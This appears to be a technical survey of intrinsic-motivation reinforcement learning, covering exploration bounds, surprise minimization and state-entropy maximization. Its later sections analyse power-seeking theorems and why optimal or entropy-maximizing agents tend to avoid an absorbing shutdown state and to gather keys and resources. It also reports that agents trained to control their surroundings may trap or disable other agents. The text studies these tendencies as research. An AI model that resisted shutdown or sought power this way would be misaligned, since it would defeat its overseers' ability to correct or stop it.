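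If the whole environment is small enough to explore, the restriction isn't necessary. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that finds near-optimal policies for all L-controllable states in a number of steps proportional to L³SA/ε², where S is the total number of states, A the number of actions and ε the allowed error in steps. This doesn't contradict the exponential result, because S can be exponentially large. In the example with forks, S is about 2.1 million.

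### Discovering and controlling states one at a time

Tarbouriech and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, DisCo ("discover and control"), keeps one list of states it can reach and another of states it has seen but can't yet reach reliably. It repeats four steps:

1. Travel to each controlled state and try every action there enough times. Add any new states that appear to the list of candidates.
2. Set aside candidates that no action from a controlled state reaches with a probability of at least about 1/L. A state that the agent enters with probability p per try takes at least 1/p steps on average.
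3. For each remaining candidate, estimate the shortest expected route through controlled states, using optimistic values for uncertain transitions.
4. If the shortest of these routes takes at most L steps, add its destination to the controlled states. Otherwise stop.

At the end, DisCo recomputes the route to every controlled state, because states it found late can provide shorter routes to earlier ones. In an example from the paper, half the attempts to reach a state x succeed in 10 steps, and the other half end after 11 steps in a state y, one step from x. The agent needs 22 steps on average to reach x if it must reset whenever it enters y, but 11 once it can continue from y to x.

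This final step lets DisCo meet a stricter standard than UcbExplore, Lim and Auer's algorithm. UcbExplore guarantees only that the agent reaches each state in about L steps, even if the state is right next to the start, whereas DisCo guarantees a route close to the shortest one through incrementally controllable states. DisCo also learns an accurate model of the transitions among these states, so it can plan a route to any of them, for any positive cost per step, without collecting more data.

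### How much exploration it takes

The table gives the main term in each bound on the number of exploration steps, without constants and logarithms. ε is the error relative to L, so ε = 0.1 allows routes of up to 1.1L steps. S is the number of incrementally controllable states within (1 + ε)L steps, and S₂ is the number within 2L steps. Γ is the largest number of these states that a single action can lead to.

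| Algorithm | Exploration steps |
|---|---|
| UcbExplore (2012) | L³SA/ε³ |
| DisCo (2020) | L³SΓA/ε² |
| VALAE (2022) | LS₂A/ε² |
| LAE (2023) | LSΓA/ε² |
| LAE with clearly separated layers | LSA/ε² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | LSA/ε² |

(Published comparisons disagree about how UcbExplore's bound depends on the number of states. The table follows Tarbouriech and colleagues, whose version agrees with a later paper that Auer co-wrote.)

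DisCo's bound is the product of the number of state-action pairs (SA), the number of tries per pair (on the order of L²Γ/ε²), and the number of steps the agent needs to reach the state for each try (about L). UcbExplore's bound has an extra factor of 1/ε because it tests policies in runs of about L/ε steps. DisCo's additional factor of Γ is small when each action has few possible outcomes, as is often the case in robotics.

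*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) reduced the dependence on L from cubic to linear. Its algorithm, VALAE, first runs DisCo with a large error to find the relevant states. It then improves the routes by following them, so it collects more data along its current routes, whereas DisCo tries every action equally often.

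The rough first pass can include states up to 2L steps away, and Chen and colleagues show that there may be exponentially more of these than states within L steps. In their construction, the start leads at random to one of L rooms, all of which lead to the root of a large branching tree. With L = 5, the agent needs nine steps on average to reach a particular room, so it controls only the start. With a radius of 10, it also controls the rooms and, through them, the whole tree, which has more than 100 million states if each branch splits in ten.

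Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, LAE, avoids this by discovering states layer by layer, as in the procedure above. Its bound doesn't include the factor Γ if every state outside the next layer takes more than L(1 + ε) steps to reach from the current one. LAE also works when the number of states is infinite, because its bound doesn't depend on that number, while earlier bounds depended on its logarithm.

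The lower bound comes from Cai and colleagues, who constructed an environment in which one action is slightly better than the rest. With L = 100 and ε = 0.1, every action in the starting state moves the agent to a middle state with probability 2%. From there, the best action leads to the goal with probability 2% and every other action with probability 1.25%. The best policy takes 50 + 50 = 100 steps on average, but a policy that uses any other action in the middle state takes 50 + 80 = 130, more than the allowed 110. The agent must therefore identify the best action. Distinguishing such similar success rates takes on the order of L/ε² tries per action, and with many middle states there are about SA actions to check.

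When ε is small, VALAE matches this bound if the number of controllable states grows only polynomially with L, and LAE matches it if the layers are clearly separated. A gap remains in the general case.

*Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms* (Gajane, Auer and Ortner, 2023) shows how to turn any reinforcement-learning algorithm with sublinear regret into an explorer, so special-purpose algorithms aren't necessary. Regret is the total loss compared with the best policy, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step shrinks to zero. The conversion treats each candidate state as a separate task and runs the algorithm on it. With one standard algorithm the bound is L²S³ΓA²/ε⁴, which scales much worse with the number of states and actions, but the result confirms that an agent can't keep its regret low without exploring.

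Experiments have been small. Tarbouriech and colleagues compared DisCo with an improved version of UcbExplore on a chain of states with L = 4.5, averaging over 50 runs. DisCo found all the incrementally controllable states sooner at each of three error levels, and its advantage grew as the allowed error shrank, as the theory predicts. They ran both algorithms without the constants and logarithms, so the guarantees don't strictly apply to these runs.

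### Control and power

State entropy is poor evidence of an agent's power over its surroundings, because it can rise when the agent loses control. If the dial breaks and sends the agent to one of 100 rooms at random, state entropy doubles from 2.30 to 4.61 nats while empowerment drops from 2.30 to zero. Coverage is much better evidence in a deterministic environment. If an agent always begins in the same state and its n-step runs end in 50 different states, it can choose among at least 50 outcomes, so its n-step empowerment is at least log 50.

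Empowerment and the number of controllable states measure choice, but they treat all outcomes as equally important. An agent that can switch seven lamps on or off has 128 possible outcomes, or 4.85 nats, so it scores higher than an agent that can only cut off a city's electricity or leave it on, which has two outcomes, or 0.69 nats. Like state entropy, both measures also depend on the representation.

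### Can a coverage-trained agent go back?

A policy trained only for coverage has no way to aim for a chosen state. If it keeps returning to all the states it visits, the average time between visits to state s is 1/d(s), where d is the long-run state distribution. The cart that picks doors at random spends 1/16 of its time in each leaf, so it returns to a given leaf every 16 steps on average, although it could drive there in two steps or fewer. An agent that covers a million states evenly returns to each one every million steps on average. Tarbouriech and colleagues object to maximum-entropy exploration because the resulting agent may be unable to reach any particular state efficiently.

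The agent's data can be more useful than its policy. The cart's records show which door leads to which leaf, so a planner can use them to find the direct route. DisCo computes its routes the same way. But no amount of data makes the button predictable, and the best possible average for reaching a room behind it is still 199 steps.

Go-Explore, a method for hard video games, stores the states it has visited, returns to a promising one, and only then explores. The original version returned by restoring a saved state of the simulator, so the agent didn't have to get back there through its own actions. A later version trained a policy to return to the chosen state.

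Every guarantee in this line of work also assumes the reset action. Without it, an agent may be unable to return to a state it has visited or leave a room it has entered. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) finds that such states strongly affect how an agent should explore when time is limited. The best policy then has to change over time, because an agent that enters a room it can't leave too early can no longer learn about anything outside it.

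## When does minimizing surprise produce more control than seeking novelty?

Suppose the room with the randomly coloured light also has a switch for the light. Whether maximizing or minimizing state entropy teaches an agent to use the switch depends on what the room does when the agent does nothing. If the light flashes by default and colour counts as part of the state, the maximizer leaves it flashing, while the minimizer learns to turn it off. If the light stays off until someone presses the switch, the minimizer has nothing to learn, while the maximizer has to find the switch.

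In *SMiRL* (2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", Berseth, Geng and colleagues propose minimizing state entropy. They argue that weather, other agents and accidents already supply plenty of novelty in realistic environments, so keeping things steady may be harder than finding something new.

### Rewarding familiar states

The SMiRL agent's reward for reaching state s is

r = log p(s),

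where p is a model of the states it has visited so far in the current episode. The surprise of a state is −log p(s), so the agent earns more in states that resemble its recent past. For states drawn from the state-visitation distribution d, here taken over a finite episode, the average surprise is H(d) + KL(d‖p). It can't be lower than the state entropy, so an agent that keeps its surprise low also keeps its entropy low.

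Within an episode, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The policy chooses an action from the current state, the parameters of p and the number of steps so far.
2. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives the log-probability that p gave to that state.
3. The algorithm adds the new state to the record and refits p.

After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy. The record starts afresh with each episode.

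The policy needs the parameters of p because the same state can earn different rewards at different times. In Tetris, these parameters record how often each cell of the board has been full. If a cell was full in 2 of the first 10 steps, leaving it empty earns log 0.8 = −0.22 and filling it earns log 0.2 = −1.61. If it was full in 8 of the 10, the two rewards swap. A policy given only the board couldn't distinguish these cases.

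The step count matters because early states change the model more. After 10 steps, filling the cell once more raises its estimated frequency from 20% to 27%, but after 100 steps, the same change raises it only to 21%. With both pieces of information, the reward follows a fixed rule, so standard algorithms apply. The agent can also plan to change the model, for example by accepting unfamiliar states now to make later ones familiar.

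The Tetris model treats cells as independent, which can greatly overstate surprise. If a 40-cell board alternated between two patterns that differed in every cell, its entropy would be log 2 = 0.69 nats, but the model's estimate would be 40 log 2 = 27.7 nats. For some of the image and robot tasks, Berseth and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress the states and measured surprise in the compressed version. That network keeps changing during training, so the reward no longer follows a fixed rule, but using it often sped up learning.

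### Tetris, fireballs and falling robots

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with ICM and RND, two novelty-seeking methods, and with agents trained on the task's own reward.

In a small version of Tetris, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching the performance of an agent trained specifically to avoid losing. The novelty seekers stacked the blocks in increasingly varied patterns instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse during training. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty seekers again got worse. These results are averages over six training runs.

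In three tests, a simulated humanoid robot started out sliding toward a cliff, stood on a treadmill that carried it backwards, or balanced on a pedestal while objects hit it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three, with twelve runs per result. At the cliff, the robot learned to brace itself against the ground. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, which produced many different falls.

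SMiRL needed an exploration bonus when the way to a calmer state was hard to find. In a "haunted house", enemies chase the agent until it gets through doors to a safe room. The doors move between episodes, so looking for them is surprising at first. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the room, but with an added count bonus the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later. A novelty bonus also improved the agent's walking on the treadmill. The two rewards can work together because the bonus compares a state with all past training, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

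The survival results depend partly on how Berseth and colleagues handled death. In Doom, the agent learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned it to a familiar starting position, so they had to make it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it could lose quickly by piling every piece into one tower, so they cleared the board after a loss and let the episode continue. With fixed-length episodes, the humanoid still learned to avoid falls at the cliff and on the pedestal, but the treadmill became difficult. Surprise minimization therefore favours survival only if dying leads to something less predictable than staying alive.

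### Sorting environments by an entropy gap

To identify environments that suit SMiRL, Berseth and colleagues compared three agents: one trained with RND, one trained with SMiRL, and one acting at random. Their relative entropy gap is

(H_RND − H_random) + (H_SMiRL − H_random).

In a stable environment, random actions produce little variety, so the novelty seeker can raise entropy a lot and the gap is positive. In an unstable environment, entropy is already high without any skill, so the surprise minimizer can lower it a lot and the gap is negative. The table shows selected results, averaged over three runs.

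| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, defending a line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Random play in Tetris had an estimated entropy of 17.1. RND raised it only to 18.6, while SMiRL cut it to 5.2. In Berzerk, an Atari game in which the player shoots robots in a maze, RND changed entropy more than SMiRL did.

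The sign of the gap is more informative than its size, because the entropies come from different models of different kinds of state. A positive gap doesn't mean that the minimizer has no entropy to reduce, since SMiRL lowered entropy considerably in Gravitar. In River Raid, SMiRL ended with more entropy than random play, so the gap partly reflects how well training worked. A designer can compute the gap only after training both agents.

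ICM and RND also aren't direct opposites of SMiRL, so their failures don't prove that a state-entropy maximizer would fail. Both reward prediction errors, whereas a state-entropy objective rewards rarely visited states even when the agent can predict them perfectly. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses this distinction to classify intrinsic rewards.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) provides a fairer comparison. It trained agents on the same reward with opposite signs, log p(s) to minimize surprise and −log p(s) to maximize it, with five runs per result. The minimizer solved Tetris and the maximizer didn't. In a static maze, the maximizer found the exit while the minimizer stood still.

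### The dark room

The agent standing still in the maze illustrates the old objection that an agent minimizing surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there forever.

The objection originally targeted the free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience in which organisms minimize long-term surprise. The principle's defenders answer that surprise is always relative to a model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an organism has prior beliefs from evolution and learning, such as an expectation that it won't be starving or dehydrated. Most organisms would therefore find being confined in a dark room very surprising. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives the same reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the dark room's limited appeal shows there is more to life than reducing surprise.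 The theory can also include exploration explicitly. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes its agents as maximizing the entropy of future states, as long as they can control those states and their observations remain likely under their model.

This reply doesn't apply to SMiRL, which starts each episode without expectations about which states it should be in. After a hundred steps in the dark, its model assigns darkness a high probability. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) makes the same point about any reward without built-in preferences. A designer can add preferences by filling the agent's record of past states with chosen states in advance. When Berseth and colleagues did this with a checkerboard pattern in Tetris, the agent tried to reproduce the pattern.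 But the designer then has to choose the agent's goal, as with a task reward.

Berseth and colleagues instead rely on an unstable environment having no dark room. In Tetris, for example, pieces keep falling whatever the agent does. This approach works only if the whole environment is unstable, or if the agent has to create the quiet place itself. It fails in the maze, where doing nothing is already predictable. It also fails if an otherwise unstable environment contains one quiet place, or if the agent can look away. The objective would also reward an agent for switching itself off, if that put it in one unchanging state for the rest of a long episode.

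An environment can also be dangerous without making the agent cautious. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared mice with simulated agents in an arena where a robot predator chases them on the way to a reward. The mice often waited near the entrance and kept to the walls, while the agents took direct routes. Adding a SMiRL-style reward barely changed those routes. However, the researchers replaced the surprise of a state with the error of a model that predicts the next one. An agent that predicts the predator's approach accurately gets almost no penalty for it, however unusual the encounter, so the result is weak evidence against SMiRL itself. (Their printed formula also has the opposite sign from SMiRL's, although they describe it as a penalty.)

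### Keeping track of what is out of sight

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the advantage an agent gains by looking away. Their agent, IC2 ("intrinsic control via information capture"), uses a model to maintain beliefs about hidden parts of the world and minimizes the entropy of those beliefs averaged over time.

Suppose a particle moves at random among ten cells in another room. An agent that measures entropy only over what it sees can reach zero by staying away. IC2 also counts uncertainty about the unseen particle, which could be in any of the ten cells and so adds 2.30 nats. Following the particle makes each belief precise, but the average of those beliefs over time still covers all ten cells, so the agent can bring IC2's entropy to zero only by stopping the particle.

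In practice, the agent's reward is −KL(b‖b̄), where b is the current belief and b̄ is the average belief so far in the episode. This partly rewards uncertainty, to encourage exploration. But taken literally, it also gives the maximum reward of zero to an agent that never learns anything about the particle, because that agent's belief never changes.

In practice, the IC2 agents learned to control their surroundings rather than remain ignorant of them. They were tested with particles that the agent could freeze, a bouncing box in a 3D room, and approaching monsters in Doom, with three training runs per method. The IC2 agents found and froze the particles, usually froze the box, and reliably shot the monsters. Agents trained with SMiRL on observations tended to hide. Agents rewarded for gaining information watched the moving objects without stopping them, and those rewarded for empowerment did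 little to control them.

IC2's model also has to include the particles, so a second policy explores wherever the model is uncertain and collects data to train it. Here too, minimizing surprise depends on some form of novelty seeking.

Controlling an environment this way can harm whatever else lives in it. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, because each is a source of uncertainty for the others. Without safeguards, an agent might also trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to make the future more predictable.

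### Two policies in one body

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) describes two policies that take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy is rewarded with log p for each observation, as in SMiRL. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of Control's total, so it tries to leave the agent somewhere that Control can't easily make predictable. In practice, only the second half of Control's turn counts, which gives Control time to recover.

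The theory assumes that each observation can come from only one state. The entropy of observations is then

H(observations) = H(d) + Σ d(s)h(s),

where h(s) is the entropy of the observations within state s. An agent that maximizes this total is drawn to noisy states, as in the noisy-TV problem. An agent that minimizes it can sit in a state with the smallest h(s), which Fickinger and colleagues define as a dark room.

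In the game, Control always returns to a dark room by the end of its turn. The second term is then constant, and Explore can raise the total only by leading the agent to different dark rooms. The proof requires a dark room that Control can reach with certainty in exactly T steps from every state. It guarantees only that the agent visits some state within T steps of every state, which is weaker than uniform coverage. With the 32-step turns used in the experiments, visiting one cell could satisfy this guarantee in an open 12 by 12 room.

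In grid worlds with four rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights, the combined agent visited more rooms per episode than SMiRL or RND. SMiRL turned to face a wall or stayed in the dark rooms. The plots show the best three of six training runs for each method, so they reflect its best performance more than its typical performance.

Another test gave the agent a dark room, a noisy room and a door. Control first learned to go to the dark room. Explore learned to go back and get as far from the door as possible. Control then learned to shut the door and lock the agent in, which made it harder for Explore to get out when it next controlled the agent. Limiting Explore's options made the future more predictable.

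In a similar room with a switch that stopped the lights, SMiRL and the combined agent both learned to press it, while RND never did.

### Splitting an episode or choosing a direction

*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a single network instead of two competing policies. Its method, MOSS, modifies the skill-learning method CIC by using CIC's entropy reward in the first half of an episode and the negative of that reward in the second half. Each half draws its skills from a separate range, so the network can learn both behaviours.

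On the URLB benchmark, with twelve runs on each of twelve tasks, MOSS's overall score was 6% higher than CIC's, and its average shortfall from expert performance was 20% smaller. Most of the gain came from the four-legged robot:

| Four-legged robot | CIC | MOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 541 | 674 |
| Run | 376 | 485 |
| Stand | 717 | 911 |
| Walk | 460 | 635 |

On the two-legged walker, MOSS and CIC had similar scores. Using one shared range of skills for both objectives hurt performance, as did minimizing entropy throughout. When Zhao and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's actions, CIC's scores fell while MOSS's barely changed. MOSS also beat a version that only minimized entropy in two Doom scenarios.

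The even split takes no account of what the environment is like. Hugessen and colleagues instead let the agent choose a direction at the start of each episode with a bandit algorithm, which tries both options and increasingly repeats the one with better feedback. The feedback after each episode is

|H_episode − H_random| / |H_random|,

the relative difference from the entropy of random actions. In Berseth and colleagues' figures for Tetris, SMiRL changed entropy by 70% and RND by 9%, so this rule would choose to minimize. In Berzerk, the changes were 2% and 10%, so it would choose to maximize.

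The adaptive agent picked the useful direction in the maze, in Tetris, and in a large field where the task was to catch randomly moving butterflies. Catching them makes the world more predictable, and the agent caught more than half without any task reward. But in a small field, it chose to maximize entropy and avoided the butterflies. An agent moving randomly already caught most of them there, so catching the rest would have differed little from random behaviour. The rule picks the direction in which the agent can differ most from random behaviour, which may not be the direction the task requires.

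Results on simplified Atari games were mixed. The adaptive agent did about as well as one trained on the score in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, but in games such as Space Invaders and Seaquest the score was only weakly related to entropy. Results also conflict on the original Atari version of Freeway, where Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimizer scored zero, while Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL did best of all their methods. The two studies used different learning algorithms and image processing, so small design choices may decide whether crossing the road or staying on the pavement is less surprising.

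### One reward for both directions

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching between opposite rewards keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. Their method, PRIME, uses a single reward:

information gain − λ × (average entropy of the next state if the dynamics were known).

The first term measures how much the agent would learn about its environment from an action, and the second penalizes randomness that learning cannot remove. In Viteri and colleagues' three-state example, this reward favours the test that a state-entropy maximizer skips. If both possible worlds are equally likely, the "test" action would earn log 2 = 0.69, while the "random" action would earn −0.69λ.

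In practice, PRIME replaces information gain with a bonus for rarely tried actions, because disagreement among its learned value estimates had fallen to nearly zero. It also freezes the reward for a fixed period so that the learning targets don't move. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it in small versions of the maze and butterfly environments and left detailed comparisons with other methods for later work.

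Once the agent has learned how its environment works, only the penalty for randomness remains. In a fully predictable maze, this penalty is zero everywhere, so standing still is as good as moving. If a quiet room is next to a noisy one, the quiet room is better. The agent can still end up in the dark room, although it first has a reason to learn what is outside.

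## Does maximizing state entropy favour keeping options open?

An agent faces three one-way doors. One leads to a room with four cells, one to a room with two cells, and one to an off-state, a single state that models shutdown and that the agent can never leave. Inside a room, the agent can stay where it is or move to any other cell in one step.

An agent that maximizes entropy across many runs takes these doors in 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of its runs, by the time-sharing rule for separate regions. It then spends 1/7 of the time in each of the seven cells, counting the off-state as a cell, and the entropy is log 7 = 1.95 nats. The agent chooses the larger room most often, but it also switches itself off in one run out of seven.

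If the designer scores entropy within each run, the agent always enters the room of four, because that room yields log 4 = 1.39 nats, compared with 0.69 for the room of two and zero for the off-state.

These results use the long-run d, which gives no weight to the step in front of the doors. In a run of only two time steps, the agent visits the start and one cell behind a door. Each door then adds one new cell, so the across-run maximizer takes each door, including the one to the off-state, in a third of its runs.

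### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied a similar choice for agents that maximize an ordinary reward. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function drawn at random and V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can earn from s under that function. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

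Suppose each cell's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the off-state, the agent can only get that state's reward, so its power is 1/2. In the room of two, it can pick the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. In the room of four, the best of four draws averages 4/5.

Their main theorem concerns which choices are best, not which have the most power, and it applies to agents that maximize long-run average reward. It compares the sets of long-run state distributions that remain available after two choices, under two conditions:

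- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. That is, swapping some states in pairs turns every distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set.
- The distributions in these two sets share no states with any others that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned to different states, and each way of doing so gives a version of that function. By the theorem, at least as many of these versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem's conditions hold in the example because swapping the off-state with a cell in the four-cell room turns "stay off forever" into "stay in that cell forever".

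A corollary is that such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state forever, whether that state is an ordinary cell or the off-state. An agent can pass through an ordinary cell on its way elsewhere, but it cannot leave the off-state once it enters. Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

More power doesn't always make a choice better. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state from which three endings can be reached, while another leads to a state from which only two of those three can be reached. The first action gives more power, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because it reaches those two endings without a detour.

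### Why the fractions match

If the rewards on the seven cells are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each cell is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best plan is to go to the cell with the highest reward and stay there. The doors are therefore best for 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of reward functions, the same fractions as the entropy maximizer's.

This happens because both calculations count cells. An agent that maximized a new random reward function in each run would spend 1/7 of its time in each cell over many runs, so it would reach the highest possible state entropy without computing entropy.

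Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, analyse a decision rule very close to this. It picks one of the reachable final outcomes at random and carries out a plan to reach it, which they compare to driving to a randomly chosen destination instead of turning the steering wheel at random. In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (a ghost, a cherry and an apple), this rule avoids the ghost two-thirds of the time. They also strengthen the earlier theorem by showing that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many reassignments of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The room of four contains four copies of the off-state, which gives the ratio of 4/7 to 1/7.

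But for a reward maximizer, 1/7 is the share of reward functions for which shutdown is best, while for the entropy maximizer it is the share of its own runs that end in the off-state. A reward maximizer with any of the other functions never enters the off-state. The theorem also doesn't cover entropy directly, because it assumes each state has a fixed reward, whereas the reward −log d(s) changes with the policy.

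The match also depends on the agent's ability to stay in a cell. Suppose the room of four forces the agent to circle through its cells forever. It still covers them evenly, so the entropy maximizer's choices don't change. A reward maximizer, however, now gets the average of the four rewards there instead of the best one. With uniform rewards, the calculation gives:

| Door | Share of the entropy maximizer's runs | Share of reward functions for which it is best |
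|---|---|---|
| Room of four, forced to circle | 57% | 16% |
| Room of two | 29% | 56% |
| Off-state | 14% | 28% |

Shutdown is now the better choice for more reward functions than the largest room is. The theorem no longer applies to these two options, because swapping states cannot turn spending all the time in one state into spending a quarter of the time in each of four.

### Does counting reward functions predict behaviour?

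In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that we can learn little about real agents from these counts. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most reassignments of that person's values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make a crime likely, because people don't acquire their values at random. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an AI system that has learned its values from reasonably well-chosen training.

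His second example replaces the off-state with "Dreamland", a large sealed region of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers could neutralize the threat by building a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in it as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

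Both objections are much weaker against an entropy maximizer. Its objective is fixed and counts states directly, so no one has to guess which values the agent will acquire. If Dreamland has 100 states and replaces the off-state, the across-run maximizer enters Dreamland in 100 of every 106 runs, and the single-run maximizer always does. The agent would treat the sheep as much the same only if its representation barely distinguished them.

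Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is different from gathering resources. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that many options can't be ranked by power, so a general tendency to seek power often doesn't predict which one an agent will choose. It argues that the tendency is more likely to be predictive when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

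### A key that opens more cells

A resource matters to an entropy maximizer if it gives access to more states. Suppose the two-cell room contains a key to a storeroom with six more cells. The storeroom stays open once unlocked, and for now the state is only the agent's position.

The door to the room of two now leads to eight cells instead of two. With scoring across runs, the agent takes this door 8/13 of the time, up from 2/7, and uses the key each time. With single-run scoring, it switches from always choosing the room of four to always choosing the room with the key. It fetches the key even though it gets no reward for having keys.

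A second copy of the key adds nothing, since the agent can already reach all eight cells. Spares help only while access is uncertain. If each key has a 50% chance of breaking in the lock, the first raises the expected single-run entropy by 0.69 nats, the second by 0.35 and the third by 0.17. Once the storeroom is open, further keys are worthless. (Access can still require a lot of a resource. If the farthest cell is a hundred batteries away, the agent has a reason to collect a hundred batteries.)

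The calculation changes if the key's position is part of the state. Suppose the agent can carry the key and drop it in any cell. Once the storeroom is open, the agent can be in eight cells and the key in nine places (the eight cells and the agent's hand), which makes 72 states instead of eight. Picking up the key then produces new states even if the key opens nothing.

Maximizing state entropy rewards rearranging objects more than owning them. An agent that covers the 72 states evenly holds the key only 1/9 of the time. Similarly, if an agent can hold between 0 and 100 coins and can collect and spend them freely, it must have no coins as often as it has 100 to cover these states evenly, whereas an agent that hoards coins would stay at 100.

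Turner and Tadepalli make a similar count for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Leaving the first room makes many more screens possible, because there are more rooms and the screen shows different combinations of items and points. An agent that maximizes a reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000 therefore leaves the room under most reassignments of the rewards among screens, provided it can find the way out. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep-learning agent, couldn't, so no choice of item rewards would have made it leave. Experiments in games can test whether agents with no task reward learn to collect such items.

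### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose an objective that avoids the off-state much more strongly. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent maximizes

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ))],

where H(A|sₜ) is the action entropy at step t and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the randomness of the next state once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set the importance of each. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this is the only measure of how widely an agent occupies future paths that is smooth, gives more credit for less likely paths, and adds up from one part of a path to the next.

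This objective doesn't depend on how often the agent has visited a state, so it isn't state entropy. With β = 0, it is SAC's objective without a task reward, which produced the coin-flipping agent in the ten-state corridor. It becomes more interesting when some states offer more actions than others.

Take α = 1 and β = 0. In a room of n cells, the agent has n actions at every step, so its value there is log n/(1 − γ). The best policy chooses each door with probability proportional to exp(γV), which is n raised to the power γ/(1 − γ):

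| γ | Room of four | Room of two | Off-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 11% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

At γ = 0.5, the probabilities happen to be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 again. A more far-sighted agent almost never enters the off-state, because it would lose the entropy of all its future actions. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its average state distribution across runs has no such reason to avoid the off-state, since a run that ends there adds a state that its other runs don't cover.

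Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in worlds where the agent could die. In one, the agent lost a unit of energy per step and could refill at food sources in the corners of four rooms. Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent moved among all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one source most of the time, even with enough random actions added to match the occupancy agent's survival. An agent that moved at random died before seeing much of the world.

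In another test, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to clear its path to the food. It led the cat clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. A simulated four-legged robot trained without reward learned to walk, jump and spin. When given an energy supply that could run out, it walked directly to a distant food source and then wandered.

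With β above zero, the objective also rewards unpredictable surroundings. An agent that could open a fence for a randomly moving pet kept it open about half the time at β = 0 and nearly always at β = 1, because a free pet makes the next state less predictable. In a world where moves had random results in one of the rooms, short-sighted agents were drawn to that room, while more far-sighted ones avoided it because they couldn't reliably get food there.

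*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't see everything. In a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, an agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. The occupancy agent kept travelling between the two sources, while agents that maximized empowerment or followed active inference mostly stayed near one.

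These agents gather resources and avoid death without a reward for either, but this depends on how the designer models death. In the grid, an agent with no energy has only one action, "stay", and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of this state to zero. If a dead agent instead had five commands that did nothing, it would receive log 5 per step by choosing among them at random, and dying would not reduce its return. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* criticises the approach more generally, arguing that the survival instinct is an implicit constraint in how the model divides the system into actions and states.

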